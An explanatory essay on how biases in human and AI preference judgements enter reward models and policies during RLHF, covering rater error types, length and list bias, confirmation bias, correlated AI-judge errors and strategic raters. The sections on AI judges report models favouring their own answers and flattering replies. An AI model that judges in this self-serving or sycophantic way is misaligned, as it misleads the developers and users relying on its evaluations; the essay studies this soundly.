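# Can a model detect bias in the judgements used to train it, and what is the risk of encoding that bias in its weights?

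## What are training judgements, and what makes one biased?

A training judgement, or label, is a verdict that developers use as training data for an AI model, such as that answer A is better than answer B, that a claim is true, or that a reply is unsafe. Language models need such verdicts because their first stage of training only teaches them to continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A large model that had completed only this first stage was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model with further training gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Part of that further training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses verdicts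 about which answers people prefer.

The judge may be a paid rater, an expert, a user pressing a thumbs-up button or another AI model. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with an automatic check of the answer, but they still need judgements for tone, helpfulness, sound advice and other qualities that no program can check. A judge who consistently errs in one direction on these qualities may teach the model the error along with the task, and the developers and the model might not notice.

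### From one choice to the policy's weights

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, each judged by four people. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors to consider. The other is 53 words long and begins by saying that it depends on the person's preference.

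The rater reads both answers and marks a preference, often on a scale. Some early projects offered eight steps, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but kept only which answer the rater preferred. The training set contains the question, the two answers and one bit of information recording the preference. It omits the rater's reasons and often lacks any reliable record of who the rater was. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment" rather than a direct measurement of quality. Because the label only compares the two answers, the preferred one may still be wrong, just less so than the other.

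Developers next train a reward model on thousands of these records. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the reward $r$. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

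Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

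$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is small when the reward model already scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. It is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, and its only evidence of quality is the rater's choice.

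The last stage trains the policy, the model that writes answers for users. The policy produces several answers to each of many questions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting version. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

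### Four ways to arrive at the same vote

Suppose ten raters judge the necklace pair and seven choose the long answer. If this pair were the whole training set, the loss would be lowest when the sigmoid equals 0.7, which happens when the long answer's reward is about 0.85 higher. Many developers take a majority vote first, which discards the three dissenting votes and widens the gap. At least four different explanations could account for the seven votes, and the reward model would be the same under each.

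The vote may contain *random error*. Suppose the instructions ask for the answer that covers more of what a buyer should consider, and the long one does, but three raters chose the short one because they were tired or clicked on the wrong side. Ten other raters would make mistakes on other pairs, and over a large dataset the mistakes would favour short answers about as often as long ones.

Training judgements may contain *systematic error*. Suppose raters are told to ignore length and choose the more direct of two replies. The shorter reply is more direct, but seven raters choose the longer one because they mistake length for thoroughness. They will probably make the same mistake on the next pair, and so will many of the raters who replace them.

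People can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If the instructions don't specify length, seven people out of ten might want a checklist and three a quick reply. This is *legitimate disagreement*, and it is common. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined samples of these pairs by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, played a part in 14% and 24%. Standard reward models still favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. That is a fault if the assistant must serve all ten people, even though every vote was honest.

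The remaining story is a *verdict in the judge's own interest*. Three raters honestly prefer the long answer. Four others think the short one is better but vote for the long one, because they work for a jeweller and want assistants to talk about jewellery at length. Clearer instructions would not help, since these four already understand the task. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analysed raters who misreport their preferences to steer the final policy. They proved that, for one existing method of combining preferences, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater does this by feigning a strong preference about a feature that no rater cares about. The theorem assumes simplified, linear rewards, so it shows that the weakness exists but not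 how often real raters exploit it.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes raters who have no preference but answer because the task requires it, a behaviour survey researchers have documented since the 1960s. Such raters introduce random error if they pick arbitrarily, and systematic error if they rely on a cue such as which answer came first. Raters can also interpret the instructions differently, since "helpful" may mean informative, comforting or practical. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ordinary comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably record real preferences, and their doubts concern contested and value-laden questions.

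Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn most of this into a measurement model. What annotator $i$ takes to be the right label for item $j$ is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the interpretation people share and $\delta_{ij}$ is that annotator's own stable and defensible reading. Three kinds of error then disturb the label the annotator actually gives: $\beta_j$, the difficulty of the item, which can trip everyone in the same way; $\rho_i$, the annotator's lasting habits and gaps in knowledge; and $\sigma_{ijt}$, the fatigue or distraction of the moment $t$ (here $\sigma$ is an error term and has nothing to do with the sigmoid). Legitimate disagreement sits in $\delta$, random error in $\sigma$, and systematic error in $\rho$ or $\beta$. Strategic voting has no term of its own, and a consistent strategist would look like someone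 with an unusual $\rho$ or $\delta$. Separating the terms takes several raters per item, many items per rater and some repeats. A dataset with one anonymous verdict per pair has none of these.

### Biased by what standard?

In the stories about the necklace, the instructions turned an honest vote into an error. More generally, the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias*, treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A referee who calls the same collision inconsistently, for both teams, is incompetent but unbiased, because the mistakes have no pattern. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects with the example of a referee who always makes the same wrong call against both teams. Those mistakes have a pattern, but the referee favours nobody, and most people would still say "incompetent" rather than "biased". The objection seems right about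 everyday speech, but Kelly's broader sense is more useful for training data, because a reward model can fit any regular pattern of mistakes, whether or not the judge was partial to anyone. The taxonomy of annotator disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation on similar grounds, since the distinction determines whether there is structure for a model to learn.

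Verifiable truth, where it exists, is the clearest standard for assessing a judgement. A proof checker can show that a rater erred in preferring a fluent wrong proof to a clumsy correct one, but no such check exists for the necklace.

Expert opinion is the usual substitute, but it works only where the experts agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for AI in mental health, documents experts who disagree because they hold different normative frameworks. In such a case, calling a lay rater biased for departing from "the expert view" would mean choosing one framework over another.

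Another standard is what the judge would say on reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defines human values as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) made this idea testable. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, and briefly explained each label. At least a month later, they reread all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of their explanations for it. Annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations, but only 83% were upheld by a majority of the other annotators. Some explanations that people still accepted on reflection therefore did not persuade most of their colleagues.

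The choice of standard can reverse a finding. Chew and colleagues analysed these same annotations twice. When they took the consensus label as the truth, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for clear ones. When they took each annotator's own later verdict as the truth, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items. They had identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels, which explains some of the ninefold difference. On ambiguous sentences, people tended to depart from the consensus and still stand by their labels a month later. The consensus standard also counts a mistake that everyone shares as the truth.

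### Three meanings of "detect"

"Can a model detect bias in its training judgements?" runs together three questions with different kinds of evidence behind them.

*Does training resist the bad labels?* Suppose a tenth of the verdicts are wrong, but the trained model still makes the right choice on most of those pairs. Training has in effect corrected most of the errors, though nobody has learned which verdicts were wrong. Measuring the model's accuracy here requires a standard from outside the labels.

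A person can use the trained model to look for bad judgements in its training data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each training judgement raised or lowered a reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons. To search for a bias towards length, they fill the trusted set with pairs in which the better answer is also concise, then treat judgements that raised the error on this set as suspect. To use this method, someone must already have an idea of which bias to look for.

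To find out whether the model can report the bias, one could ask it directly whether its raters overvalued length, or whether the verdict on the necklace was sound. The model can answer well only if it has the relevant knowledge and its training has not taught it to say something else.

A policy can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might pad every answer but, when asked, correctly explain that raters tend to reward padding. Another policy might be unaffected by the bad labels but unable to describe them.

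### What it means for a bias to be "in the weights"

A bias is in a model's weights when it appears on new inputs with no judge present. For example, the policy answers a question about wedding rings in 356 words where 53 would do, although the seven raters are no longer involved and nobody ever compared answers on that subject. A developer can also get long answers by telling the model in the prompt that the user likes them, but that effect ends when the developer deletes the instruction. An effect of training lasts until further training changes it, even if the developer later deletes the raters' verdicts from the dataset.

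The definition concerns behaviour, so applying it doesn't require locating the bias in the network. It applies separately to the reward model and the policy. The reward model has the bias if it scores padded answers higher on questions that were not in its training data, and the policy has it if it writes padded answers. Either model can have the bias without the other. For example, a reward model may favour length while the policy has had too little training on the reward model's scores to change much.

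How far a bias spreads has to be measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that a reward model infers a single score from a limited set of comparisons, and that outside the range of those comparisons the data no longer determine the score. Two reward models could rank the answers to every shopping question in the training set the same way, but differ on whether a patient asking about a drug dose should get one paragraph or ten.

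## Which biases do human and AI judges bring to training data?

Researchers have measured some biases in judges many times and have only proposed others. The best-supported findings concern AI judges, which often share the same mistakes and rank their own text higher than other judges do. The evidence on human raters is thinner. They favour lists and tend to shift towards an AI answer they have already seen, but in a controlled test they did not share most of the reward models' preferences. Work on raters who misreport on purpose is so far theoretical.

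### Length, lists and flattery

Longer answers often contain more information, so votes on ordinary answers cannot show that raters reward length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by building pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, structure (use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or praising the question) or vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

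The study used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an ordinary answer to add more of the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Judges compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For example, one answer about the benefits of exercise names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other puts them in a numbered list. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human verdict. Four reward models and three general-purpose AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same kinds of pairs.

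A model's *skew* is the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with more of the feature. Its *miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated, because it may prefer the feature equally often but on different questions. The reward models picked flattering answers about as often as people did, yet disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs.

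Across all features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Choosing at random would give 50%, and the reward models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier answer in 60.1%. People liked lists about as much as the models did, so lists produced the least disagreement, about 15% for the reward models. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

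The models showed most of the bias in this test. The reward models had all learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and its labels partly explain the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its comparisons. Where only one answer contained a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. Where only one contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can apparently turn a slight preference like this into a strong one, perhaps because jargon in ordinary answers often accompanies real expertise and is easier to learn than the expertise itself. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

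The human majority is the standard here, so people's own liking for lists counts as correct. The findings on flattery also differ outside the controlled test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Flattery may be easier to notice and resist when it is the only difference between two answers.

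Raters may also favour a confident tone, which none of the five features captures. A wrong answer can be short, plain and specific, and still sound confident. Measuring how much raters reward confidence would require pairs of answers that differ only in how confident they sound.

Other studies find that human labels are unreliable but give less evidence of which way they are biased. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, with the preferences of eight reward models. Just over a quarter of the labels matched the preferences of at most three models. Some labels were plain mistakes. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred a response that advised talking with the dog first over one that suggested a bed and toys. But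 disagreement with reward models is doubtful evidence that a label is wrong, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such models differ considerably from humans in their preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that, in two preference datasets, the answers of raters who contradicted themselves leaned in one direction rather than varying at random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is a large effect for what sounds like routine data cleaning, although the new verdicts are not necessarily correct.

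### Raters who have already seen the answer

Raters often have to judge answers they could not have written themselves, and many will assume the model is usually right. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, then leads them to judge its answers more favourably.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. The transcripts suggest that people did not gain this advantage by cross-examining the model. On MMLU, a set of factual exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.52 human turns, compared with 5.60 for those that ended in a wrong answer, and people did best when they asked the model nothing.

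Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy does better than either the person or the model working alone, but it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions that the person can't answer. The evidence is only a correlation, and hard questions presumably also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on a second task, with questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

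They then ran two experiments of their own. In the preliminary one, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, and people who could consult it freely got 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. It recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants first put a probability on each answer. They revised the probability after seeing GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and revised the probability again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right (it was right on 75%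 of the questions). Half of them also got six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The research questions did not help. Participants who had them got 73% right and those who didn't got 74%, while copying the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. After researching the model's answer, people grew more confident in it even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

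This is worrying for training data, because a rater in that position would approve a wrong answer, and checking would make them more confident in it. But the result comes from one experiment with 12 wrong answers. Everyone saw the model's answer before searching, so the design can't cleanly separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of researching surgery or evidence law in 20 minutes. Recchia and colleagues also caution that expert judges or stronger methods of checking might do better.

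### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters who read distressing material for long periods, with heavy quotas and little support, may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. They call this *rater state bias*. Unlike a bias that comes from a stable trait, such as a rater's politics, it would change if the same person worked under other conditions.

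Their argument starts with a simple mixture. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstrained rater prefers the more comforting of two answers, let $\delta$ be the amount by which strain raises it, and let $f$ be the share of judgements that raters make under strain. The probability in the pooled data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If strain affects a fifth of the judgements and makes each one 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, the pooled probability of favouring it rises by 3 points. For a pair that would otherwise split evenly, a reward model that fits the data exactly would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher. This difference is small for one pair, but it could recur on every prompt about grief or loneliness. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may also shift together, in which case comparing their judgements would not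 reveal the problem.

All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested the hypothesis. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from comparing a chatbot's answers. The most direct of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that raters should increasingly prefer unconditional validation as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require records on individual raters, which only companies and their vendors hold. Outsiders can check whether models are unusually comforting on distressing prompts, but a company might have made its model warm on purpose.

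### AI judges agree with one another more than with people

Developers could use AI judges to avoid relying on tired and deferential human raters, but AI judges have many biases of their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) surveys earlier work showing that AI judges favour answers based on position on the page, length and sentiment, among other things. Developers can counter position bias by shuffling the answers, but errors that every available judge makes are harder to deal with.

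Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, had four language models, each with five prompts, label 2,459 YouTube replies as rational or not. Most of the 20 combinations matched the human coders about 85% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched the human label on about 4% of replies, but they did so on about 20%. On the rest, they disagreed with people more often than independent errors would predict.

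To find out why, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated annotators with different kinds of error. The best match came from annotators who all agreed on the easy fifth of the replies and otherwise deviated at random from the models' most common answer rather than the human one. The labels were meant to test whether satirical videos were linked to rational replies. Human coding showed no significant link, but every AI annotator produced a positive one. The published results cover only this concept in detail, and the models are now old.

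Newer work also finds that AI judges agree more with one another than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, three AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.83 with one another and about 0.65 with human raters' scores, while the human raters' scores correlated at 0.71 with one another. Part of that gap may arise because AI judges are less noisy than people. But if both groups measured the same quality and differed only in random noise, the correlation between them should be about $\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.71} \approx 0.77$. The observed 0.65 is lower, which suggests that the judges and the people were scoring somewhat different things. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports excess agreement even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading of the instructions,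 reluctance to give top marks or the human raters' own disagreements.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors matter. Nine judges from seven model families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The truth was the majority label of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

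$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The errors also leaned towards false contradictions, with about half of the mistakes on those items labelling something a contradiction when it was not. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

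Kohli's comparison figure for human annotators on the same dataset is 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours humans because it also uses a human majority as the standard.

Stronger AI judges make fewer errors, but they are more likely to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. The correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, although these come from three different companies and each chose the right answer on 91–93% of the pairs. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark, since three accurate judges will all seem to err when the reference label is wrong. Mistaken labels matter more when the judges make few errors of their own.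 However, the correlation was just as high on a safety dataset where the three models' average accuracy was only 71%.

The evidence conflicts on whether choosing judges from different companies makes their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and between accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found that leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. They got more independent evidence by combining leading models with small ones, because the correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07.

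On some tasks, AI judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge checked 90 responses for violations of a written rule. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.71 between the judge and the people and 0.76 among the people. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used AI judges to mark answers to riddles from many cultures and also found agreement close to the human level. But its judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and some of these favoured the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected.

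Several teams have found, on different tasks, that AI judges tend to share errors, which makes this one of the better-established biases. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, and judges that agree closely with people on average can still make the same mistakes as each other.

### Raters who save effort

A judge may also gain something from one verdict rather than another, even if it is only not having to type a number. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. (The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors.) Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to supply the correct value for any figure they marked wrong.

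People who had to do the extra work marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. Because the extra work changed which errors people made more than how many, a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the bias towards accepting the AI's figure. The effect was small and comes from one experiment, though survey researchers have long known that respondents give answers that spare them follow-up questions.

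Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did not do meaningfully better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may have already been trying and the task was beyond some of them. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. Putting three wrong figures at the start did not make people more suspicious later.

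Attitudes towards AI mattered more. People who had viewed AI and automation more favourably in a survey a week earlier let more of the AI's errors through, and sceptics were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. The result still suggests that recruiting raters who are enthusiastic about AI could bias a dataset towards accepting the AI's suggestions.

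### AI judges and their own text

An AI judge has no bonus to win, but it may still favour text that it wrote. A simple count of how often it prefers its own answers can't show this, because its answers may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with the problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. For each answer, the bias is

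$$D = (\text{average rank from the seven other judges}) - (\text{rank from its own author})$$

A positive number means that a model ranked its own answer closer to first than the other judges did. All eight models had a positive average, and the overall figure was 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest, at 2.94. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7, roughly the middle of the field. The smallest was 0.32, for a Qwen model whose answers were the weakest. That model rarely ranked itself above a competitor, so a count of wins would have shown little self-preference.

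Claude Opus 5's measured bias was 0.97, but it could hardly have been higher because the other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0. The differences between models are therefore less informative than the fact that all eight are biased in the same direction.

Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent the bias, and the judges are probably responding to a familiar style or to shared ideas about what a good answer contains. The bias was smaller in simulated conversations between doctors and patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, but still clear. In the question-answering test, answers that were twice as long also ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for which model had written them. Doctors had not finished their own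 blind review, so a model may sometimes rank its own answer more accurately than the other seven do.

Self-preference is large and well replicated. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in models that judge descriptions of images, and also found signs that judges favour related models. In nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen, the judge favoured the other model's output. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's own answers, so it can't separate a preference for the family's answers from a preference for the judge's own.

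The bias can also pass through training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied "student" models trained on text generated by another model. Judges favoured students whose training text came from the judge itself, from a model with an inheritance relationship to the judge, or from another model in the same family. The study concludes that this bias is harder to detect than those identified earlier, which makes sense, since the judge reads the student's writing rather than its own. A developer who uses one family of models to write example answers and to judge the results may mistake the family's style for quality.

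### Raters who misreport on purpose

Human raters can have a stake in what a model learns, which gives them a reason to misreport their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. They show that two existing methods for combining different raters' preferences are not strategyproof.

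In one of their examples, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A offers half a unit of each, and answer B offers three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method picks A. Suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like brevity. A then appears worthless to that rater, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The liar's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the honest rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

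Ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces to the way reward models pool votes. The pooling resembles a Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, so a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, within its model of RLHF, that raters always gain by exaggerating their preferences. When raters choose between two answers, they exaggerate by voting more consistently than their real preferences warrant. For example, a rater with a mild preference for brevity might honestly choose the brief answer in 60% of similar pairs. Exaggerating the strength of that preference fivefold raises the figure to 88%, and exaggerating it more would help the rater further.

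Closing the loophole completely can leave raters much less satisfied with the trained model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, can in the worst case deliver only $1/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best policy would, however many votes are collected. The proof treats training as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. Following one voter works badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options works badly if nobody wants either.

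A proposed compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median on each feature, which limits the influence of an extreme report. Under further assumptions about which policies are available, raters gain less from lying as each supplies more comparisons. But the method requires a record of which rater made each comparison, and many preference datasets don't include one.

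A paid rater who compares a few hundred answers, without knowing which model the ratings will train, has little reason to misreport their preferences. A company or political group that could submit thousands of votes through a public feedback button would have more reason to do so.

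## Why does training average out random error but keep systematic error?

A model trained on judgements moves towards the verdict its judges usually give on each kind of case. Random mistakes rarely change which verdict is the usual one, so with enough data they stop mattering. But when most judges make the same mistake on a kind of case, that mistake is the usual verdict, and the model learns it. More judgements from similar people only reinforce it.

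### What the loss rewards

In the necklace example, the loss was lowest when the reward model gave the long answer a 70% chance, because seven of the ten raters had chosen it. The same rule holds for any comparison. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability $q$ on some kind of case, and the model gives that choice probability $p$. The average loss is

$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is zero at $p = q$. The model therefore minimises its loss by matching the judges' rate of choosing A, whether or not A is the better answer.

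A "kind of case" here means any group of cases that the model can distinguish from the rest. The same pair of answers rarely appears thousands of times in a reward model's training data, but thousands of pairs share a feature, such as a list in one answer or a question about medicine, and the model pools the judges' decisions on those pairs.

A simple learner that takes a majority vote within each kind of case illustrates the effect of more data. The table gives the chance that the result is wrong when each judgement independently has a 30% or 55% chance of being wrong.

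| Judgements pooled | Each wrong 30% of the time | Each wrong 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% |
| 11 | 8% | 63% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 84% |
| 1,001 | practically zero | 99.9% |

The arithmetic is the same in both columns. Pooling selects the more common verdict, which is wrong in the last column.

### How much random error a learner can tolerate

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a limit for classification tasks, in which every item belongs to one of $K$ classes. They assumed that a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong and that a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other $K-1$ classes. If $p_k(x)$ is the true probability that item $x$ belongs to class $k$, then the probability that its label names class $k$ is

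$$q_k(x) = \left(1 - \alpha - \frac{\alpha}{K-1}\right) p_k(x) + \frac{\alpha}{K-1}$$

The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant. While the factor is positive, the class that was most probable before is still the most common label. The factor is positive as long as

$$\alpha < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

Below that rate, a network whose estimates approach the real label frequencies as the data grows will become as accurate as any classifier can be. It doesn't need to be given the noise rate or to identify the bad labels.

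With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong. If 80% of the labels on pictures of digits are wrong, a picture of a 3 is still labelled "3" 20% of the time, and each of the other nine labels appears only about 9% of the time. With two classes the limit falls to 50%. This lower limit applies to preference data, because a comparison between two answers has only one possible wrong verdict.

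Mistakes can also pile up on one wrong label when there are many classes. Priebe and colleagues trained networks on ten-class image collections after changing some of each class's labels to the next class, so that some 3s were labelled 4 and some 4s were labelled 5. Concentrating the mistakes this way lowered the limit on the noise rate from 90% to 50%.

Lopsided error rates do subtler damage. Suppose moderators miss 30% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. They will flag a reply that has probability $p$ of being harmful with probability

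$$0.7p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.6p$$

This passes one half only when $p$ passes two thirds. A classifier trained on their labels will therefore approve replies that are, say, 60% likely to be harmful. For two classes with error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both below one half, the best achievable error can grow by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2|\alpha - \beta|}{1 - 2\max(\alpha, \beta)}$$

which is 2 for these moderators. The whole cost falls on borderline replies. Where the right answer is clear, the best achievable error is zero and doubling it changes nothing.

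The theorem does not cover errors that depend on the individual item, which Priebe and colleagues leave for future work. This is a large gap for training judgements, because a rater who overvalues length makes mistakes only on pairs where the worse answer is longer.

### The experiments of 2017

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues found the same tolerance in practice five years before this proof, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They gave each training image its correct label once, then added many copies of the images with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for every correct one. At that level, about 11% of the labels were right, compared with 10% if all of them had been random. A network trained on this data recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

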